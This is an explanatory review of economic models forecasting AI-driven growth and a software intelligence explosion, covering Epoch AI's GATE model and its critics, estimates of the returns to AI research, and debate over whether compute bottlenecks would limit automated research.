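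GATE's planner chooses investment inside the model, so spending responds to its expected payoff. In Davidson's model, investors start scaling up spending when AI could automate 6 percent of tasks, and then follow a path he set in advance. GATE's planner needs no such trigger and spends heavily years before AI earns much. Users can also test how a research subsidy or a legal cap on training runs would change investment, which a fixed spending path cannot show.

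GATE relies on the strong assumption that its planner knows from the first day how much compute full automation requires and what returns research will bring. The planner also acts for the whole world, without rival companies or governments, and counts every benefit as its own.

Epoch AI built three add-ons to weaken these and other assumptions. One reduces the effect of research spending, to represent firms that capture only part of the value of their research. In another, the planner doesn't know whether automation will stall at some point until training runs reach that point. In the third, workers never move to another task after AI takes over theirs.

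### Where the default numbers come from

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) puts the number of parameters at over forty. These parameters matter most for the speed of takeoff.

| Parameter | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | US estimates for capital and labour |
| Compute for full automation | 10^36.5 FLOP | Judged, from Cotra's Bio Anchors |
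| Share of the remaining distance over which automation happens | 0.55 | Judged |
| Tasks AI can do at the start | 10% | Worked back from past spending on computing, and a study of US automation |
| Returns to hardware research (r) | 5.2 | Fitted by Davidson to graphics chips |
| Returns to software research (r) | 1.25 | Fitted to fields such as computer vision and chess |
| Exponent on the cost of buying chips fast | 4 | Judged |

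GATE's elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61, is based on data about substitution between labour and capital. Knoblach, Rössler and Zwerschke reviewed how easily the American economy substitutes one for the other, and found elasticities between 0.45 and 0.87. Epoch AI took a value near the middle of that range and applied it to tasks, although the review did not measure substitution between them.

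Both estimates of r are for research labour, but GATE's input is money, and each additional dollar buys less labour. GATE therefore multiplies both estimates by 0.35, which gives returns to spending of 1.8 for hardware and 0.44 for software.

The 0.55 sets the threshold C₀. Epoch AI reasoned that AI might automate a substantial amount of work within a decade, and that at the current pace the largest training run would by then reach about 10^30.5 FLOP. The distance from there to full automation is 55 percent of the whole distance, counted in factors of ten. Epoch AI says it has only weak evidence for this number.

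### Growth of 23 percent in 2027

With these defaults, the planner immediately moves about a fifth of world output into AI. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), a follow-up by two of the model's authors, puts this at $25 trillion for 2025, compared with an estimated $200 billion a year in actual spending on compute at the time. World growth then reaches 23 percent in 2027. It passes 20 percent a year when AI can do about 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year, the usual threshold for "explosive growth", when AI can do between 50 and 70 percent. Even with conservative settings, according to the post that launched *GATE*, the world has enough compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

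Epoch AI does not endorse these figures. Its documentation describes them as conditional forecasts, which hold only if the model's equations and settings are correct, and recommends using the model for its general dynamics rather than its numbers. It also warns that the solver sometimes fails to find the best plan, and suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether a strange result persists. Potlogea and Ho call the 23 percent figure "extremely unlikely".

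AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) nonetheless includes Epoch AI's estimate in a chart of growth forecasts, alongside those of Goldman Sachs and the OECD.

### Objections from economists and AI researchers

Epoch AI published a review by the economist Ben Golub, who praised the model highly and recommended it for a journal. Golub's main doubt was about the fixed elasticity. AI that now does routine work for experienced professionals may later supervise or replace them, so a single constant is unlikely to describe the whole transition. Golub also disliked the idea of accumulating digital workers, since companies switch them on and off as needed and accumulate algorithms and chips instead.

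The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin were harsher. On their podcast Justified Posteriors, in the episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), both put the chance of such growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. They objected that GATE uses a single number, the elasticity of substitution, for how easily any task can replace any other, even when the tasks are as different as trimming hedges and driving a bus. Benzell argued that most pairs of tasks may be easy to swap while a tightly linked minority limits total output, and advised users to set the elasticity low. Other economists think these bottlenecks are severe. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* cites a model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI raises output by only 4 percent by 2040.

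Benzell's strongest argument was about physical work, since a digital worker in GATE can do any automated job without a robot. Benzell reasoned that if a quarter of work could be automated without new equipment, 20 percent growth in 2027 would require AI to take over that entire quarter almost immediately.

Benzell also rejected the planner, arguing that AI would move enormous amounts of income from workers to owners of capital, so investment would depend on how much those owners save and on government policy. A model with a single representative household leaves out the difference between workers and owners. Several laboratories would also duplicate one another's training runs, which a single planner would not do. Fradkin called a single household inadequate but pointed out that useful growth models rely on one too. Both still valued GATE as a way for economists and AI researchers to see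 each other's assumptions.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought GATE's forecasts were too slow. He found even the website's fast scenario, built from 95th-percentile settings, much less aggressive than his median expectation. He objected that the model in effect ignores AI that is faster or better than people, and he could not see how it allowed for AI speeding up research. The equations support the second point, since money is the only input to research and AI affects it only by making the world richer. Potlogea and Ho agree that a software intelligence explosion is out of reach in GATE, because it would require the whole economy to grow by something like 1,000 percent a year.

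### The authors' reply

Potlogea and Ho responded to the criticism that the model lacks bottlenecks by turning on all three add-ons. Growth was then 12 percent a year at 40 percent automation, about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the twentieth century, and it still became explosive near full automation. Much stricter limits on substitution usually did not prevent a large acceleration either.

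Potlogea and Ho had less success explaining why the model's planner invests so much more than real investors do. Cutting the returns to research barely changed the planner's spending in 2025. Adding a 50 percent chance that automation stalls at 30 percent of tasks lowered it from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, still far above actual spending. They suggest that real investors may also hold back because they fear regulation or taxes, are uncertain about robots, or follow one another, but they can't identify the main reason. They take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm that AI development can do. Golub's review also raises possible harms, including dangerous weapons, and notes that slower research might be better for society. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that the gap could also mean that investors rightly doubt the model's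 assumptions.

GATE's developers also take some comfort in being criticised from both directions. This is a weak defence because, although leaving out robots makes the forecast too fast and leaving out AI researchers makes it too slow, nothing ensures that the two errors cancel. Their robustness checks are limited because every version keeps the planner and the assumption that enough compute eventually automates every task.

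### Wrong settings or a wrong mechanism

Changing the settings can change when growth surges. When Fradkin lowered the 0.55 setting to 0.4, the surge came in 2028 instead of 2027. But Benzell entered the most pessimistic values the website accepts and still got 10 percent growth in 2030. If no permitted settings avoid a takeoff, the problem can't be only the choice of settings.

The planner is the most likely reason automation comes so early in GATE. The model sets the threshold for new automation at a level that would take about ten years to reach at the current pace of scaling. The planner can reach it in a year or two because it is allowed to put most of the world's chips into one training run, count the gains from longer thinking toward the threshold, and spend a quarter of world output on more chips. The result describes what a united and fully informed world might do if the parameters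 were right. As a forecast of actual investment, it was wrong in the first year, when the world did not spend $25 trillion on AI.

That failure is little evidence for or against the model's other two parts, which link compute to automated tasks and automated tasks to output, because the world never supplied the compute they take as input. The prediction of growth above 20 percent at 30 percent automation seems to belong to the output part, but it also depends on the planner, because growth depends on how quickly tasks are automated. By the CES calculation, automating 30 percent of tasks can raise effective labour to at most 2.5 times its starting level. If that happens in four years, it adds more than 20 percentage points to annual growth. Over 15 years it adds about 6, even if capital keeps pace.

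About a year before the podcast, Benzell had suggested a remedy to Tamay Besiroglu, one of GATE's authors. The model could let users set the saving rate instead of deriving it from the planner's welfare. Users could then enter actual investment and check whether the predicted automation and growth followed.

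## Estimating the returns to AI research (Eth, Davidson and Houlden, 2025)

GATE rules out a software intelligence explosion because its only research input is money. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson dealt only with such an explosion in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assumed that AI systems already do all AI research and that the stock of chips stays fixed, then asked whether software progress would speed up or die out.

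These assumptions remove the parts of Davidson's earlier model that had the least data behind them. Once automation is complete, modellers don't have to guess how much compute it takes to automate a fifth of all tasks, or how fast investors will buy chips. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends only on whether the returns to research, r, are above or below 1. Modellers can estimate r from human researchers before AI replaces them, because it relates research effort to better software regardless of who supplies the effort.

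After full automation, if extra researchers never duplicate each other's work, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month, the next four take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days with r = 3, and 41, 55, 74 and 100 days with r = 0.7. Even with r = 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in under a year, which Eth and Davidson guess is about as much as the best AI systems now gain in a year from software, chips and spending together. Automated research could therefore begin with a year of fast progress even if r is below 1.

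### From two growth rates to r

The best-documented AI field is computer vision, where the estimate takes three steps.

1. Measure how fast efficiency doubles. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed to reach a given score in image recognition halved about every nine months.
2. Measure how fast research input doubles. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, counted the authors of papers that the database OpenAlex files under both computer vision and deep learning. Their results imply that this number doubled about every 13 months.
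3. Divide. Efficiency doubled 13/9 times for each doubling of authors, which makes r about 1.45.

The division is exact only on a balanced growth path. Erdil and colleagues call it the naive method and compare it with three others. Linear regression takes logarithms of the standard equation, so that λ and β become slopes, but it needs frequent measurements, and measured efficiency must never fall. Maximum likelihood adds random noise to the equation and finds the parameters that make the observed history most probable. Bayesian inference starts from a broad range of plausible parameters and narrows it with whatever data exist, even a single growth rate.

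The choice of method can change whether the estimate of r is above or below 1. For the chess program Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of playing strength, which they converted into efficiency, and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, while maximum likelihood gives 0.83. Division goes wrong when λ is small and growth is uneven. Both conditions held for Stockfish, where λ was about 0.4 and efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers added a neural network.

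No AI field has a record as detailed as Stockfish's. For computer vision and three other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average growth rate of efficiency, so they used the Bayesian method. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill repeated the analysis for Epoch AI and added language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). In August 2025, Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden, an economist, chose their own value for the returns to AI research after full automation. They used it to simulate the explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025).

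| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| | Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| | Solvers for logic puzzles (SAT) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| | Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
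| | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software in general | | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software after full automation | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |

For the fields other than chess, the ranges are 90 percent intervals. The last two rows are judgments that start from such estimates. Most of the central values are above 1, but only the intervals for logic solvers and language models lie entirely above 1. The estimates also change with small differences in method. Ho and Whitfill used the same two OpenAlex categories for computer vision as the 2024 survey but got a central value 0.18 lower.

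These intervals understate the uncertainty because they are calculated assuming that the equation fits the field. Erdil and colleagues warn that a single growth rate cannot show whether it fits at all.

### Five steps from 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden started from the 2024 estimate for computer vision, which they rounded to 1.4. That estimate applies to human researchers with a growing supply of chips, so they adjusted it for AI researchers with a fixed supply.

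| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| × 2 | Cheaper training also buys smarter AI researchers, which helps more than running extra copies | 2.8 |
| × 1.45 | Fine-tuning, better prompts and better tools improve a model after its main training | 4 |
| × 0.75 | Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| × 0.56 | Researchers stop getting ever larger machines, each with its own easy discoveries | 1.7 |
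| − 0.5 | Ideas get harder to find in the years before full automation | 1.2 |

Two of the five adjustments rest on measurements. Davidson and Houlden got the 0.56 by dividing the nine-month doubling time by the 16 months that Davidson had used in 2023. The 16-month figure, from OpenAI, is for a fixed level of performance, which partly removes the benefit of larger machines. The factor of two in the first row is a compromise between experiments on small models, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. The last adjustment follows from their assumption that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, and the 1.45 and the 0.75 are judgments.

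The adjustments nearly cancel, so the result stays close to the raw figure, but each is large enough to move r across the threshold. If the first multiplier were 1.7, as the small-model experiments suggest, the final estimate of r would be 1.02. With a multiplier of 2.5 it would be 1.5, and without that multiplier it would be 0.6.

To check the result, Davidson and Houlden also counted only the gains that let AI run on less compute, not gains in ability. This gave an r between 1 and 2, which they consider broadly consistent with 1.2. The check is weaker than it looks because it omits the three downward adjustments, which would lower its estimate to between 0.3 and 0.6.

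They then spread the probability evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of 1.2. The paper's 60 percent chance that progress accelerates after automation follows from this choice, because 58 percent of the probability lies above 1. The same spread around 0.6 would give a 27 percent chance.

### Simulating the explosion

Whether progress speeds up is only part of the forecast, so the simulation needs three more inputs.

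| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of software progress when AI takes over research | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling on software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain in speed from more researchers in parallel, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The speed-up depends on what "full automation" means. Davidson and Houlden define it as replacing every researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. Progress speeds up by much less, because experiments still need chips and researchers get in each other's way. An earlier survey asked five AI researchers about this scenario, and their answers imply that software progress would be about ten times faster. A simple economic formula gave a factor of 15. Davidson and Houlden chose 8 because weaker AI systems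 would already have found some of the easy improvements.

The parameter p combines λ with the share of progress that comes from labour rather than experiments. Eth, Davidson and Houlden set λ at 0.6 and the labour share at 0.5, but they know of no good evidence for the value of λ.

To estimate the ceiling on software progress, they compared AI training with human learning. A brain performs roughly 10^24 FLOP in 30 years, and they assumed that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28. Software could therefore improve about ten-thousandfold before it learned as efficiently as a person. They added another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain, such as more and better training data and faster signals. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, an author explained that this range came from asking people to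 guess the size of possible improvements. The author agreed that the range should be much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

In each simulated step, software doubles, and the next doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long. Then r falls by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. Software had recently been doubling every three months by the paper's measure, which counts gains in ability as well as efficiency. Davidson and Houlden assumed that software and chips each account for half of recent AI progress, so "three years of progress" means six years of software progress without any new chips.

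| | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of AI progress | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years of AI progress | 18% | 12% |

Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, and the simulated explosion starts from AI that already equals human researchers.

With the median inputs, the first doubling takes 11 days, an eighth of the usual three months. The doublings get shorter until the ninth, which takes 10 days. By then r has fallen below 1, so they get longer, and the 26th, at the end of the year, takes 34 days. Twenty-six doublings amount to 6.5 years of software progress, or a little over three years of AI progress. If every doubling had taken 11 days, the year would have brought 32 doublings, or four years of AI progress.

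In the median case, the feedback loop barely accelerates progress before the approaching ceiling slows it down. The three years of progress come from the initial eightfold speed-up, a parameter set by judgement. The value of r matters more for the extreme outcomes. Ten years of progress in one year requires both returns that stay high and a distant ceiling, a combination the authors consider plausible but unlikely.

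This tail depends heavily on the inputs. One variant of the simulation starts earlier and lets AI take over research gradually, so it omits the last downward adjustment, which raises the median r to 1.7, and places the ceiling three factors of ten further away. The chance of three years of progress in one hardly changed, at 59 percent, but the chance of ten years in one rose to 32 percent.

Davidson and Houlden call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and trust its results to at most one significant figure. They defend only the broad pattern that progress, averaged over a year, could easily be three times as fast as now and might be ten times as fast, but would need a new paradigm to be 30 times as fast.

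### Retraining

One objection to a fast software explosion is that new ideas have to go into a new model, and training one from scratch takes months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that training runs for the most advanced models can now take three months or more. If software doubles every ten days, researchers would make nine doublings during a three-month run, before the first of them reached a finished model.

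The reply is that better software reduces the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, and developers can use some of that gain to finish sooner instead of building a more capable model. Davidson and Houlden model this by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. Suppose software normally has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. With this requirement it has to double six times, because one doubling goes into shorter training runs. Progress accelerates more slowly, but any r above 1 still produces acceleration.

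In the simulations, the rule changed every probability by two percentage points or less. It also makes the later slowdown milder, because developers can lengthen training runs again as progress slows.

This answers the objection only if developers can keep giving up efficiency for speed. At ten times the current pace, a three-month run would have to finish in nine days. Developers could also skip some full training runs and keep improving an existing model. But Chan and colleagues, who include Eth and Davidson, found no direct evidence of how far either approach can go.

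### What a count of authors leaves out

Every estimate in computer vision and language relies on counts of people who publish papers. Ho and Whitfill point out that these counts don't directly measure the many people who train models and leave out ideas from neighbouring fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which let signals skip layers of a network, and this idea owes much to computer vision. Including academic researchers from other fields would probably make input grow more slowly and so raise r. However, according to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the simple model overstates the case for an explosion if a field's progress partly comes from software progress elsewhere.

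Ho and Whitfill also tried to measure research input directly, from OpenAI's staff and spending on compute between 2022 and 2025. In continuous rates, compute grew by 130 percent a year, staff by 85 percent and training efficiency by 110 percent. With compute weighted at two thirds, about its share of research spending, total input grew by 115 percent a year. Dividing efficiency growth by input growth gives an r of 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. The count of papers gives about twice that for language models. The OpenAI measure is also incomplete, because it ignores all research outside the company.

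Even a good record of inputs might not show that research effort causes progress. Erdil and colleagues tested this with 66 years of data on the productivity of the whole American economy. The number of researchers and productivity had grown so nearly in step that the data held about as much information as three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues therefore could not rule out that research effort, as measured, had no effect. They could rule this out for chess, because testing and efficiency moved more independently there.

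In AI, compute may also have caused some of the gains, since it grew rapidly alongside the number of researchers. Some inventions, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large savings only in large training runs. Chan and colleagues conclude that estimates from this period may include gains that came from chips rather than researchers, and that r would be lower with chips held fixed. They also list reasons why r could be higher. Most estimates ignore improvements made after the main training, and one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

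### Whether past returns carry over

The method also assumes that the old ratio will hold in conditions that have never occurred. Economists have tested the standard equation on economies where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but after automation, research labour might grow a hundredfold in months. As Ho and Whitfill note, the equation sets no limit on how much work researchers can do at once, so it implies that a large enough AI workforce could make unlimited progress almost immediately. In reality, some experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

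Davidson and Houlden guard against the worst of this with the ceiling and the declining r, but they admit that r could decline faster or slower than they assume.

Even a correct r would not determine how fast an explosion goes, because different pairs of λ and β can give the same r. Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields. With these values, each doubling of software takes 76 percent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times today's pace in about a year and a half.

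A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Most economists expect it to less than double the pace, because some work is duplicated. If p = 0.3, Davidson and Houlden's median, replaces the 1.40 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about six years. The data can't settle which value is right, since the 90 percent interval for λ in computer vision ran from 0.29 to 6.02 in the 2024 survey.

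Ho and Whitfill argue that more statistical analysis of existing records would add little. They propose experiments instead, such as giving randomly chosen research teams different compute budgets and comparing what the teams invent. Such a test would address the largest disagreement about r, which is how much to lower it once experimental compute stops growing. Davidson and Houlden lower their estimate by a quarter. Under a common economic formula, Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds on compute divides every estimate by three, and all of theirs then fall below 1.

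## Whether compute holds back automated research (Whitfill and Wu, 2025)

If a company automated its research without buying more chips, it would have many more researchers thinking up experiments and no more capacity to run them. How far this lowers r depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and the compute used for experiments. (GATE's σ measured how well one task in the economy replaces another.)

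### Multiplying the researchers by 100

Let L be research labour and K experimental compute. The constant-elasticity function combines them into research effort F:

F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ is the weight on compute. Suppose that γ is 0.5 and that K, L and F all start at 1. Now multiply labour by 100 and leave compute alone. If σ = 0.5, the inner exponent is −1 and

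F = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) = 1.98

If σ = 2, the inner exponent is one half and

F = (0.5 + 0.5 × √100)² = 30.25

| Research labour | Effort, σ = 0.5 | Effort, σ = 1 | Effort, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| × 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| × 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| × 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

With σ = 0.5, adding more researchers shrinks labour's term towards zero and leaves only the compute term, so it can at most double the effort. With σ = 2, labour's term keeps growing and compute hardly matters.

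Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this function into the standard equation and worked out when progress accelerates with the chips held fixed. If σ is above 1, the usual condition r > 1 is enough. If σ equals 1, r must exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 3 when compute has a weight of two thirds. If σ is below 1, effort has an upper limit, and progress keeps accelerating only if β is negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as software improves. A fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

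A σ below 1 still allows a temporary burst of faster research, which can be larger the closer σ is to 1. Davidson calculated the maximum speed-ups in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). With compute fixed and equal weights on compute and labour, unlimited labour makes research 2 times as fast at σ = 0.5, 4 times at 0.67, 32 times at 0.83 and 1,024 times at 0.91.

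### Inferring σ from company budgets

Epoch AI's researchers had earlier argued for a tight limit by borrowing a σ of 0.7 from a study of American factories, which puts the ceiling at about six times the current pace. Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate from AI companies themselves. They assumed that each company chooses its mix of staff and compute to get its research done as cheaply as possible, which gives

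ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/p)

where H is the number of staff, w their wage and p the price of a unit of compute. Suppose that compute halves in price and wages stay the same. With σ = 2, the company buys four times as much compute per employee, so its compute bill per employee doubles. With σ = 0.5 it buys 1.41 times as much, and the bill falls by 29 percent. The slope of a line through such data is therefore an estimate of σ.

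The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Most are for DeepMind and OpenAI, and the rest are for Anthropic and DeepSeek. Each company has its own constant, which removes lasting differences between companies. Headcounts come from the database PitchBook and include all employees, not just researchers. Wages come from DeepMind's accounts and OpenAI's early accounts, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. For compute prices, Whitfill and Wu used the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using.

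Whitfill and Wu had no data series for research compute, so they estimated it as one third of the compute each company used to train its models. The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year.

The regression gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, compute per employee rose more than in proportion. On this estimate, automated researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

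### Counting experiments instead of chips

Whitfill and Wu then considered the possibility that researchers need experiments of nearly the same size as the best current models. As those models grow, the same chips run fewer such experiments. They replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments,

E = x · K/T

where T is the compute that the company uses to train its models. The factor x allows for learning from smaller runs. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are informative enough, x is 1,000. The estimating equation gains one term:

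ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/p) + (1−σ) · ln T

With the same 27 observations, the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, additional researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

The two versions differ only in the term for T, which treats either compute or near-frontier experiments as the scarce input. Compute became cheaper relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages because training runs grew so quickly. Over the same years, wages took a falling share of research budgets. In the compute version, this means companies shifted spending towards the input that was getting cheaper, which implies that compute easily replaces labour. In the experiments version, they spent a growing share on an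 input that was getting more expensive, which implies that they couldn't replace it with labour.

Whitfill and Wu see a point in favour of each version. The compute version has better data behind it, but if it were correct, adding T to the regression should not have changed σ, and σ changed enormously. This test is weaker than it sounds because they assume that research compute is always a third of T. That assumption makes the number of experiments constant and puts T, along with any errors in it, on both sides of the equation. They acknowledge in a footnote that the experiments estimate "could be badly wrong" because the number of experiments is constant.

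The one-third ratio is doubtful. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind released models took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, both Chinese companies. By these estimates, other research spending was three to nine times as large as spending on final runs, not a third as large. An error of the same size every year would do no harm because the constant would absorb it, but one estimate per company can't show whether the ratio has changed.

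The estimates also move with the sample and the method.

| Sample or method | σ, compute version | σ, experiments version |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but an elasticity of substitution of 0.89 is below 1, so research effort has a ceiling if compute is fixed. With equal weights on compute and labor, the ceiling would be about 330 times the starting level, too high to matter early in an intelligence explosion.

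Both versions fit the data well, and their standard errors are small compared with the gap between their estimates of σ. But each standard error measures only the uncertainty about σ assuming that version is right. Fitting σ to the data therefore doesn't establish whether it is above or below 1, and the forecast depends on this.

The data also don't cover the relevant range, because compute per employee rose over the decade, whereas automating research with a fixed stock of chips would lower it, perhaps a hundredfold. Observations near the present mix of compute and researchers are little help in predicting the effect of such a change. In the first table, doubling the researchers raises effort by 33 percent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 percent if it is 2, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. With a hundred times the researchers, effort is 15 times as high with σ at 2 as with σ at 0.5.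 Some modellers leave this question out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers only how AI replaces human thinking in research, and explicitly excludes bottlenecks in experimental and training compute.

### Algorithms that need large machines

A fixed supply of chips could also hold back progress by limiting training runs. The standard equation treats algorithmic efficiency as a single multiplier, so a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier estimate put the efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

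They trained small models, changed one component at a time, and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy in predicting text. Most changes saved less than half of the compute. The separate gains multiply to a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but the changes together reduced it only 7.9-fold. Even after adding generous estimates from other studies for things they did not test, such as better data, the total at small scale stayed under 100-fold.

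Most of the missing gain seems to come from the switch from the LSTM to the transformer. The LSTM is an older network design that processes text one word at a time. It needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy accuracy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending these curves to 2023 training budgets gave the transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better division of compute between model size and training text, which also helps more at larger scale, added a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88 percent of the total 3,360-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

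The study measured the gap widening, but it extrapolated the gap's size in 2023 from models with at most 29 million parameters, and better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. It also leaves out improvements made after the main training. Cunningham and colleagues summarize the result as progress of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the frontier. For the same growth in research input, the slower rate gives an r less than half as large as the faster rate does.

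For an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues replace the usual formula for capability, C = A · T, with

C = min(A, T) · T

Here T is training compute, and an algorithm delivers its full benefit only if T is at least as large as A.

| Algorithmic efficiency A | Training compute T | A · T | min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
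| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

With T fixed at 100, capability can't exceed T², or 10,000, however good the algorithms become. At that limit, better software no longer produces better AI researchers, so the feedback loop stops even if r is high. The discoveries still raise capability once compute catches up, as the last row shows.

Past data might not reveal this limit. The two formulas give identical results while compute stays ahead of algorithms. If algorithms were ahead, the usual method of calculating A as C/T would return T, and modellers would record algorithmic progress that came entirely from buying chips. Gundlach and colleagues found a milder form of this problem. If a developer trains the same modern transformer design with more compute each year, the design's efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year when measured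 against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against a plain transformer.

Limited compute might also prevent researchers from recognizing good ideas. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm whose benefits grow with scale can look unimpressive in a small test. A University of Chicago team found in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that researchers had first found three of the largest, including the transformer, in runs of about 10^19 FLOP. That is roughly an hour on one Nvidia H100 chip, and about seven orders of magnitude less than a frontier run. The commenter argued that small experiments need only predict which ideas will work at large scale, even if the benefit is smaller in the small run.

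In the experiments version of the model, x would rise if AI researchers became steadily better at predicting large runs from small ones, and the same chips would then provide more useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu note that a constant x has no effect on whether an explosion happens.

### Redesigning research around scarce chips

Davidson's main reply to the bottleneck argument is that companies would reorganize their research. Charles Jones has suggested that firms at first can't make good use of a sudden influx of workers, because their methods suit the old mix of inputs, but later invent methods that suit the new mix. This would explain why estimates of σ over longer periods tend to be higher, and why a value of 1 describes long-run growth well. Firms run by people may need years or decades to adapt, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might need only days or weeks. They could run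 smaller experiments, design them better, stop failing ones early and speed up all the software involved. A company would use whichever of these methods was least limited by chips.

Cunningham and colleagues make a similar argument about training. Developers may have found algorithms that favour large runs because their compute was growing. They had little reason to look for algorithms that needed more chips than they had, and they couldn't have validated them. If compute stayed limited, they might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

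Better software also lets the same chips run more experiments. If each doubling of A doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, then both inputs to F, and so F itself, grow in proportion to A. The condition for acceleration then returns to r > 1 for any σ. But the number of experiments doesn't grow this way if they must stay close to the size of the best model, because better algorithms raise the effective compute of the experiments and of the final run by the same factor.

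Davidson responds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen greatly over the past decade, since training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it hasn't. This is good evidence against a σ near zero in the experiments version. It doesn't rule out a milder bottleneck, because the number of researchers rose over the same period and could have partly made up for the drop in experiments.

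Factory estimates of σ also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best one, and the median answer was six times. Most of the economic estimates imply that even unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress less than tenfold, which Davidson finds implausible.

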